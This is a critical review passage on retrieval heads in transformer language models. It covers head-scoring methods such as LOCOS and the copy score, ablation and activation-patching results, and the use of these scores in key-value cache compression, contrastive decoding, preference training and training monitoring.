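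The attention-only control is a better reply to the charge of circularity, because it selects heads without looking at the answer's logit, and removing them still does a lot of damage in several models. The circularity is also less troubling than it sounds, because a head that reads the needle and raises the correct answer is doing what most people mean by retrieval. The ablation also shows that removing about 4% of the heads in Qwen3-8B is enough to make retrieval fail. The scoring method doesn't guarantee that result, since hundreds of other heads could have compensated.

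### Recall, arithmetic and literal needles

Gema and colleagues tested whether the ablated heads are necessary for everything the model does, using three tasks whose answers are not in the prompt: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 popular questions from PopQA, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Ablating the heads left performance on these tasks close to normal, while performance on NoLiMa collapsed. The heads are evidently not needed for every use of the prompt, because the model could still do arithmetic, which requires reading both numbers in a question like "What is 47 + 23?"

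They summarise the contrast in a dissociation score, which is the proportional loss on NoLiMa minus the proportional loss on the other tasks. LOCOS scored highest in every model. This doesn't show that its heads are more specific to retrieval than copy-scored heads, because doing more damage overall can also raise the score. Ablating 50 copy-scored heads in Qwen3-8B lowers NoLiMa performance by 27%, so the dissociation score would be only 0.27 even if the other tasks were unaffected. A set of heads whose ablation eliminated NoLiMa performance and lowered performance on the other tasks by 20% would score 0.80.

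The control questions are also short, whereas NoLiMa prompts are thousands of tokens long, so the ablation might interfere with long prompts in general. Asking for the sum of 47 and 23 after 5,000 tokens of irrelevant text would test this.

The heads that LOCOS found on NoLiMa also matter for literal retrieval. When Gema and colleagues ablated them on ordinary needle tests, performance fell in five of the six models, though more slowly than on NoLiMa. They infer that some of these heads serve both kinds of retrieval and others serve only the non-literal kind.

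The second group is harder to establish. NoLiMa is the more difficult test, and the same damage often lowers scores more on difficult tasks, as it did on Anand and colleagues' fragile tasks. The heads were also chosen on NoLiMa, which makes a larger drop there more likely. Stronger evidence would be a two-way contrast like the one Feucht and colleagues found, with some heads needed for literal needles but not for NoLiMa, and others the reverse. Copy-scored heads are an obvious candidate for the first group, since removing 50 of them lowers Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score by only about a quarter.

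### Transfer to MuSiQue and BABILong

Gema and colleagues next ablated the top 50 heads from NoLiMa on two tasks they hadn't used for scoring, MuSiQue and *BABILong* (2024). BABILong is a benchmark that spreads short facts through very long documents and includes 20 kinds of reasoning task.

They used the BABILong tasks that require two and three supporting facts. In one example, Daniel picks up a football in the bedroom, drops it, picks it up again and goes to the kitchen, while other people move between other rooms. The model is asked where the football is. The text mentions the kitchen but also the other rooms, so the model has to follow both Daniel and the football to choose between them. According to *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), the stories contain 2 to 68 facts in the two-fact task and 4 to 320 in the three-fact task.

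In Qwen3-8B, ablating the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. BABILong's stories use only a few rooms, so 0.20 may be little better than guessing.

Across all six models and both tasks, the picture is mixed:

| Result | Number of the 12 cases |
|---|---|
| LOCOS heads do more damage than copy-scored or random heads | 6 |
| Ablating LOCOS heads lowers accuracy by at least 0.10 | 8 |
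| Ablating random heads changes accuracy by no more than 0.05 | 11 |

On MuSiQue, ablating copy-scored heads from needle tests did more damage than ablating LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. These are three of the six cases in which LOCOS didn't come first. But on BABILong, ablating copy-scored heads slightly raised accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, while ablating LOCOS heads lowered it in every model.

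Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue needs both literal and non-literal retrieval. This makes sense, since its answers usually appear in the text and the model can copy them once it has found them. But BABILong's answers are also in the text, so this alone can't explain the difference between the tasks. They may differ more in how the model finds the answer, which takes connecting paragraphs in MuSiQue and tracking changes over time in BABILong. Neither explanation accounts for how heavily the results depend on the model family.

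In these three newer models, heads chosen for reciting a needle matter more for MuSiQue's multi-step questions than heads chosen on a test of inference, whereas Wu and colleagues' masking results on MuSiQue were inconclusive. The copy score can therefore find heads that also matter for a task quite unlike recitation, even though it does badly on NoLiMa. Neither score gives a list of heads that is reliable for all three tasks.

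### The direct-path assumption

LOCOS treats a head's output as if it reached the unembedding unchanged. This direct-path assumption introduces errors because the final normalisation rescales the output, later heads can amplify or cancel it, and later MLPs can transform it. The rescaling affects all heads at a step in mostly the same way, so it hardly changes their ranking. The effects of later heads and MLPs can make a score badly wrong, particularly for heads in early layers.

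In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found cancellation in a small four-layer model, where six heads in the third layer together remove about 90% of what one head in the first layer writes. Direct logit attribution still credits that first-layer head with raising "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The credit stayed the same when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the sentence to choose the word. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching.

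LOCOS partly follows the first recommendation, since its prompts use several names. It also subtracts the contribution from outside the needle, which removes anything a head writes regardless of what it reads and would probably catch the head in this example. It can't detect a head that writes the right name only from the needle and whose output is later erased.

The opposite error, missing a head that matters, is at least as important. A head can be essential because its output determines where later heads attend, even if it doesn't raise the answer's logit. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) notes that many components work this way, and that projecting their outputs straight onto the vocabulary gives "illusory" interpretations. In the question about where Anna's brother works, the head that retrieves "Tom" raises the logit of "Tom", but the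 answer is "Oslo". Neither LOCOS nor the copy score would give that head any credit. LOCOS is therefore better suited to finding the last head in a chain than the first.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) gives more support for direct projection. It compared the projected outputs of components in GPT-2 with their measured direct effects on the logits, and found that the two differed mainly in size. But the measured effects, like the projections, exclude everything that passes through later layers, so the comparison supports ignoring the normalisation but not ignoring later heads and MLPs.

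Gema and colleagues tested part of the problem on Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer so that that layer's intermediate vectors predict the model's final output. Most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60 of 62, though two heads in layer 11 scored highly only with the correction. The correction is linear, so it can't account for what an MLP does to a head's output.

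Gema and colleagues also used the tuned lens to investigate why attention alone had done better in this model. The corrected score closed much of the gap when many heads were ablated, but when few were ablated, the heads picked by the uncorrected LOCOS score were the most damaging to remove. The direct-path assumption therefore can't fully explain the reversal, and Gema and colleagues conclude that attention to the needle carries information in this model that their linear measures of what a head writes don't rank consistently.

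### Disagreement with activation patching

Activation patching avoids the direct-path assumption because the patched output passes through all the later layers. Gema and colleagues compared it with LOCOS in two models. They removed or scrambled the needle, restored one head's output from the intact prompt, and measured how much this raised the correct answer relative to its strongest competitor.

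| Model | Heads in both top tens | Layers of the top ten by patching | Layers of the top ten by LOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 22–35 | 29–34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 35–45 | 0, 35, 41 and 47 |

Two unrelated lists of ten heads would usually share none, so the methods agree more than chance would predict. Both also favour late layers, which suggests that LOCOS doesn't favour them merely because late heads are closer to the output. But most of the top ten differ. Gema and colleagues accept that LOCOS finds a group of heads that matter collectively, not heads that each matter alone.

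A head that needs others to be active may have no effect when patched alone, so the overlap between the patching and LOCOS lists doesn't show which is better. Ablating the top 50 heads from each list and comparing the damage would be a fairer test. Patching takes about a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS, because it needs another run for every head on every prompt, so it was limited to two models.

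The heads in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B are suspicious. Gema and colleagues say these heads could be an effect of the direct-path assumption or part of a group whose members compensate for each other. In either case, they can't be connecting a landmark with a person. In the first layer, the vector at each position contains information only about its own token, so a head reads the same information at "Opera House" whoever lives next to it, and its query can't reflect the question. Such a head could at most raise the logits of names that occur in the prompt, and this would raise its LOCOS score because the correct name is in the needle.

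*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a more precise intervention that would suit LOCOS well. It keeps a head's attention fixed and replaces only the value vector that the head reads at a name, using one from a prompt with a different name. The paper does this because a head's output can look like copying when projected onto the vocabulary even if that part of the output doesn't drive the model's behaviour. If the same replacement at the needle for the top LOCOS heads made the model answer with the other name, this would show that those heads carry the answer itself.

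### Known answers and independent tests

LOCOS requires more labels than the query-focused score, because it needs both the exact position of the evidence and the exact answer. It also depends on how the model words that answer. If the reference answer in the ferry example is "dawn" and the model writes "sunrise", no step counts as correct. LOCOS seems designed for such paraphrases, but it can score this one only if the reference answer is "sunrise".

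The needle also has to be the only important source. If the rest of the document contains related information, the subtraction lowers the score of a head that gathers evidence from several places. Gema and colleagues mention this limitation and note that they tested no mixture-of-experts models. All their detection prompts were in English and at most 5,000 tokens long, a tenth of the maximum length in Wu and colleagues' tests.

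No independent replication or direct criticism of LOCOS seems to have appeared since July 2026. The most useful missing comparison is with the query-focused score, which wasn't among Gema and colleagues' baselines. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, zeroing the top 5% of heads by a version of that score lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's recall of spoken digits from 98.3% to 0, while zeroing random heads left it at 96.9%. But reciting digits is literal retrieval, so we can't infer from this result how the score would do on NoLiMa.

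## Copy scores in memory compression, decoding and training

Engineers have used heads found on needle tests for tasks such as summarising reports, completing code and citing sources. Success on a new task doesn't prove that these were the right heads for it, because the same method might have worked with others. Researchers can check this by running the method again with heads chosen in a different way, but not every study does.

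### The key-value cache

To write each token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them at every step.

The cache grows with every token. In many models, several heads share one set of keys and values. A model with 32 layers, eight such sets per layer and 128 numbers per vector stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a prompt of 100,000 tokens fills about 13 GB.

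Compression methods delete most of these entries, which is risky because they may contain the answer. But a head that only reads the last few words can lose its older entries without harm. If retrieval heads are the ones that need distant text, they should get most of the memory.

### HeadKV

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built HeadKV on this idea in *Not All Heads Matter*. They saw two problems with using the copy score to divide the memory. The score measures only copying, and it is 0 for nearly 70% of heads, so it can't rank those heads against each other.

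They therefore changed both the needle and the formula. The new needle contains a reasoning step, a wrong answer and a right answer. In their example, the model has to work out from two ages that John is younger than Mary, and then retrieve John's favourite thing rather than Mary's. If $a_{t,i}$ is the head's $i$-th largest attention weight at step $t$, and $N$ is the length of the inserted answer, the new score is

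$$S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{t,i}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the } i\text{-th position lies in the right answer}]$$

A head can now score without putting its largest weight on the answer, and the token it attends to doesn't have to match the one the model generates. If the whole needle counts as the right answer, head C in the earlier baker example scores at least 0.40 instead of 0.

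Although the prompt involves reasoning, the formula counts only attention to the right answer, so a head that reads the two ages gets no credit. The score might still favour heads that can tell the right answer from the wrong one, but it would miss a head that compares the ages.

HeadKV first gives every head the same allowance of memory entries, then moves part of each allowance into a shared pool and distributes the pool in proportion to the scores. For example, if each of 1,024 heads starts with 128 entries and half of each allowance goes into the pool, a head with 1% of the total score ends up with 64 + 655 = 719 entries, while a head with a score of 0 ends up with 64. HeadKV fills each head's allowance with the tokens that receive the most attention from the last eight tokens of the prompt.

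Fu and colleagues compared several ways of setting the allowances, which averaged 128 entries per head. The table gives average scores on six question-answering datasets, including MuSiQue, and on BABILong.

| How the allowances are set | Llama-3-8B: questions | Mistral-7B: questions | Llama-3-8B: BABILong | Mistral-7B: BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all heads | 26.43 | 26.65 | 54.16 | 40.83 |
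| Copy score | 30.38 | 31.01 | 55.16 | 42.94 |
| New formula, original needles | 31.04 | 31.02 | – | – |
| New formula, reasoning needles | 32.00 | 31.41 | 56.84 | 43.09 |
| No compression | 32.90 | 32.98 | 57.04 | 45.29 |

On the question-answering datasets, the copy score alone provides 71% of the total gain over equal allowances in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The reasoning needles help at least as much as the new formula does, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' search experiments the formula mattered more than the data. On MuSiQue alone, the new score is 0.45 points better than the copy score in Llama and 0.08 worse in Mistral, so there is little sign that it especially helps with questions that combine several facts.

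The same allowances also help on tasks less like the needle test. On one code-completion task, Llama scores 54.57 with equal allowances, 59.92 with the copy score and 60.21 with the new score. It scores only 54.05 with the full cache, so deleting entries seems to help on this task, and a high task result doesn't show that the method kept what the model normally uses. On summaries of government reports, Llama loses 8.9 points under compression with equal allowances. Using the copy score recovers only 1.3 of those points, and using the new score recovers only 1.9.

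All these comparisons hold the rest of the method constant, so they are better evidence than a comparison with a different compression method. However, Fu and colleagues report the best of eight settings for the size of the shared pool, and equal allowances have no such setting to tune. They also don't test the method with scores shuffled among the heads, which would show how much of the gain comes from uneven allowances regardless of which heads get more.

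### CompressKV and DuoAttention

HeadKV uses its scores to decide how much each head keeps. In *CompressKV*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use a selected group of heads, which they call semantic retrieval heads, to decide which tokens to keep. Many earlier methods pooled the attention of all heads for this purpose, and Lin and colleagues argue that pooling deletes critical tokens because it ignores the heads' different functions. Their method resembles Zhang and colleagues' use of a few heads to rank passages, but it selects cache entries instead of documents.

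*DuoAttention* (2024) sorts heads into two groups by training a gate for each head, rather than by counting copies. Retrieval heads keep the full cache, and streaming heads keep only the first tokens of the prompt and the most recent ones. A head could therefore qualify as a retrieval head through any use of distant text that the training task requires, even if it copies nothing.

### The same scores with two ways of dividing memory

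In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) test whether heads chosen on a summarising task work better than HeadKV's. They join several unrelated documents and ask the model to say how many there are and list keywords for each. A head's score is its average attention from each keyword in the output to the same keyword in the source, using the occurrence with the largest weight. They call the high-scoring heads summarisation heads, but the score still depends on verbatim reuse. The top 20% of heads overlap heavily with the top 20% under the copy score and under HeadKV, and most of the differences are lower in the rankings.

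Their experiments include a baseline called DuoAttention, but it uses HeadKV's scores instead of DuoAttention's learned gates, giving the full cache to the top-scoring quarter of heads. The results therefore don't show how well learned gates work, but they allow a comparison that the other studies lack, of two sets of scores and two ways of using them. The table shows accuracy on MRCR, a test of retrieval from long conversations, for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and colleagues trained further. Every compressed version keeps 25% of the cache.

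| Scores | Division of memory | 64K tokens | 128K | 256K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadKV | All or nothing | 85.80 | 89.82 | 73.78 | 39.10 |
| HeadKV | Proportional | 68.52 | 74.81 | 66.98 | 44.36 |
| Summarisation | All or nothing | 70.56 | 79.55 | 65.24 | 28.45 |
| Summarisation | Proportional | 85.09 | 87.19 | 83.29 | 48.86 |
| – | No compression | 95.01 | 96.38 | 88.60 | 63.84 |

Which scores work better at 64,000 tokens depends on how memory is divided among the heads. HeadKV's scores do 15 points better than the summarisation scores when each head keeps everything or almost nothing, but 17 points worse when memory is proportional to the score. Proportional division depends on how steeply the scores fall as well as on their order, so the summarisation scores may do better there because of how steeply they fall rather than how they rank the heads. This could be tested by taking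 the memory allowances the summarisation scores produce and assigning them, from largest to smallest, to the heads in HeadKV's order.

The scores carry information about which heads need memory. When Liu and colleagues reversed the summarisation allowances, accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell from 87.19 to 8.21, even though this kept three times as much of the cache. Low-scoring heads matter too, at least in very long prompts. Setting scores below the average to zero raised accuracy slightly at 64,000 tokens but lowered it from 83.29 to 70.03 at 256,000.

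On other tests, the choice between the two scores hardly matters. With proportional division, they differ by at most 0.4 points on BABILong, where both nearly match the full cache. On MRCR with Qwen3-32B, HeadKV leads at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens and the summarisation scores lead at 16,000 and 64,000. Liu and colleagues also found that recalculating HeadKV's scores on their further-trained Qwen2.5 model gave worse results than keeping the original model's scores, so scores measured on the model in use are not always the most useful.

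### Choosing heads for each prompt

*PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) chooses the heads again for each prompt instead of using a fixed list, because the heads that need memory may differ between tasks. The model starts its answer and continues until it produces the first token with real content, which excludes tokens such as articles, punctuation and programming keywords. The method then scores each head by its largest attention weight on any single position in the prompt, leaving out the attention sink and the most recent text.

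They compared this with HeadKV's reasoning version on long-context recall (RULER), mixed long-document tasks (LongBench) and code generation (HumanEval). Another baseline, AdaKV, sets the allowances based on attention while the model reads the prompt. All methods in a column have the same memory budget: 10% of the cache for RULER, 1.5% for LongBench and 40% for HumanEval.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: RULER | LongBench | HumanEval | Mistral-7B: RULER | LongBench | HumanEval |
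|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaKV | 81.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 36.7 | 21.3 |
| HeadKV | 80.6 | 47.3 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 38.8 | 35.4 |
| HeadKV with improved token selection | 81.6 | 47.6 | 67.1 | 74.9 | 39.1 | 36.6 |
| PeekKV | 89.9 | 48.7 | 72.0 | 75.9 | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| No compression | 93.9 | 50.8 | 69.5 | 85.8 | 43.0 | 42.1 |

PeekKV's lead over HeadKV on RULER is about nine points in both models, but the causes seem to differ. In Mistral, better token selection alone brings HeadKV to within a point of PeekKV. In Llama, it adds only one point, so the choice of heads may explain more of the gap. Another test on Llama supports this. When Go and Park selected tokens by attention from the prompt instead of the answer, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but when they also chose the heads that way, it fell by another 10.6.

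The needle-test heads do surprisingly well on code. In Mistral, HeadKV beats PeekKV on HumanEval by 4.3 points, or about seven of the 164 problems. On three sets of tool-calling questions, the two methods differ by at most three answers out of 100 in Llama, but PeekKV leads by about ten on each set in Mistral. A fixed list of heads can therefore remain useful on tasks unlike the one it came from, but how useful depends on the model.

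Go and Park also measured how well attention at a single token predicts which heads are most active over the whole answer. The ranking of heads at the last token of the prompt has a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking for the full answer, and the ranking at the first token of the answer has a correlation of 0.77. On HumanEval, where answers open with about five formatting tokens on average, the correlation is only 0.41 at the first token because of this formatting, but 0.77 at the first content token. These results are a reason for caution with the query-focused score, which measures attention only before the answer begins. But Go and Park use the same kind of attention measure for the prediction and the final ranking, so a high correlation shows that attention is stable but doesn't show that the model depends on those heads.

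*Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (2025) selects heads by the quality of the model's reasoning instead of by attention, using reinforcement learning to adjust each head's use of the cache. The method reduces the cache by 20–60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the paper reports that the heads it finds are distinct from retrieval heads. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' results on GSM8K, because written-out reasoning may need both groups of heads.

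### Contrasting a model with a masked copy

Masking can also show which parts of an answer depend on retrieval. DeCoRe, a decoding method published in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, contrasts the intact model with a copy of itself that has its retrieval heads masked. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 45% and "Oslo" 40%, while the masked copy gives them 60% and 10%. "Oslo" depends much more on the masked heads, so a strong enough contrast would choose it even though the intact model slightly prefers "Paris". (These numbers are invented.)

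Contrasting a model with a copy that has certain heads masked works whenever the masked model makes the errors one wants to avoid. Masking other heads might produce equally useful errors, so a control that masks random heads is essential. Ma and Okazaki ran this control in *From Interpretability to Performance*, which applies the same contrast to training.

The RetMask method starts with ordinary chat instructions. The intact model writes one response to each instruction, and a copy with its retrieval heads masked writes another. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the intact model's response by raising its probability relative to the masked copy's. In one example, the masked copy shortens the company name "Chengdu Push Bio-technology" to "Chengdu" and drops part of the address. Training could therefore teach the model to keep track of such details.

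Ma and Okazaki chose the heads by copy score, using needle tests of up to 5,000 tokens, which gave 40 heads for Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, but the evaluation used HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-context task. The table shows results for Llama on prompts of 128,000 tokens. The control used a copy with 40 random heads masked, all from outside the retrieval group.

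| Task | Before training | RetMask | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of inserted facts | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 58.58 | 59.71 | 59.00 |
| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.92 | 84.28 |
| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 43.84 | 40.93 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |
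| Average | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |

About a third of the average gain also appears in the control, so that part doesn't depend on masking retrieval heads. Summarisation has the largest gain of any task, 5.6 points, but it improves even more in the control. The control also does better on recall, the task most like a needle test, although recall had little room for improvement. The evidence that these particular heads matter comes mainly from re-ranking, citations and questions about long documents. The 70% improvement in citations that Ma and Okazaki highlight is a rise of about two points from a very low score.

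With a different set of chat instructions, citations and re-ranking improved again, and the control did worse on both. The score on long-document questions, which had improved before, fell slightly to 41.87. The gains in citations and re-ranking are therefore the most reliable. Both tasks require the model to refer back to particular passages, which may be why they depend on heads that copy.

The evidence from other models is weaker. In Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, RetMask raised average scores at every length tested, while the control lowered them. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask beat the corresponding control by only 0.14 points at 128,000 tokens. A second control, which masks random heads from the whole model, has an average of 45.86 in one table and 45.37 in another, but its seven task scores average 44.89. RetMask scored 45.62, so it is unclear which did better. Each result also comes from a single training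 run, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

Ma and Okazaki also chose each model's copy-score threshold by testing two values on HELMET itself, with a grading method that used fewer resources. In that pilot, training Qwen raised its score by 1.20 points with a threshold of 0.05 but only 0.16 with 0.1. The reasoning version of Olmo-3 improved with the lower threshold and got worse with the higher one. Gains on a new model or benchmark may therefore be somewhat smaller than those reported.

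They suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the copying, because masking those heads then changes the responses more. This is plausible, but they tested only four models, and the distribution for the reasoning version of Olmo isn't comparable with the others.

During training, the copy scores of Llama's masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training evidently affects the heads it targets, but this doesn't establish that stronger copying caused the gains. In another experiment, Qwen learned from responses by Llama and a masked copy of Llama. It improved almost as much as with its own responses at most lengths, though not at 128,000 tokens. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the kind of error in the rejected responses, whichever model's heads produce it. Ma and Okazaki didn't compare the copy score with another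 method for finding retrieval heads, such as the query-focused score.

### Copy scores as a training monitor

A developer who extends a model's context wants to know whether more training is still helping. Testing this directly takes extra work, because a base model has to learn to follow instructions before it can be evaluated on most benchmarks. Liang and colleagues examined whether copy scores could be used instead while training Hunyuan-A13B.

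They calculated the scores on needle prompts from LongBio, a benchmark of artificial biographies. At each stage, they also gave a copy of the model brief instruction training and tested it on three benchmarks. The table shows how closely four measures of the base model correlated with the results. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, so the table reverses the sign of its correlations.

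| Measure of the base model | RULER questions | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average copy score of the initial retrieval heads | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy on needle tests | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity of the answer on needle tests | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The correlations are less impressive than they look because they come from only six stages of one training run. Copy scores and benchmark results both tend to rise during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate with the results. None of the correlations with LongBio is statistically significant. Copy scores track LongBio results least well, although they come from LongBio prompts. This is possibly because LongBio's test questions include paraphrases and pronouns, but six data points are too few to establish this.

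Perplexity also predicts performance on all three benchmarks slightly better than the copy score does. Both use needle prompts with the correct answer supplied, but perplexity doesn't require recording attention weights. It kept improving until about 150 billion tokens of training, whereas accuracy on needle tests was already perfect from 50 billion. Copy scores might still help explain why a model improves, but they have no clear advantage over perplexity for monitoring training here.

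Liang and colleagues didn't check whether the average score of another group of heads would track progress equally well. A stronger test would compare models trained for equally long on different data, to see whether those with higher copy scores also perform better. Zhao, Yin and Durrett came close to this when they compared training datasets, and they found that head scores were strongly linked to performance for citations but only weakly for MDQA.
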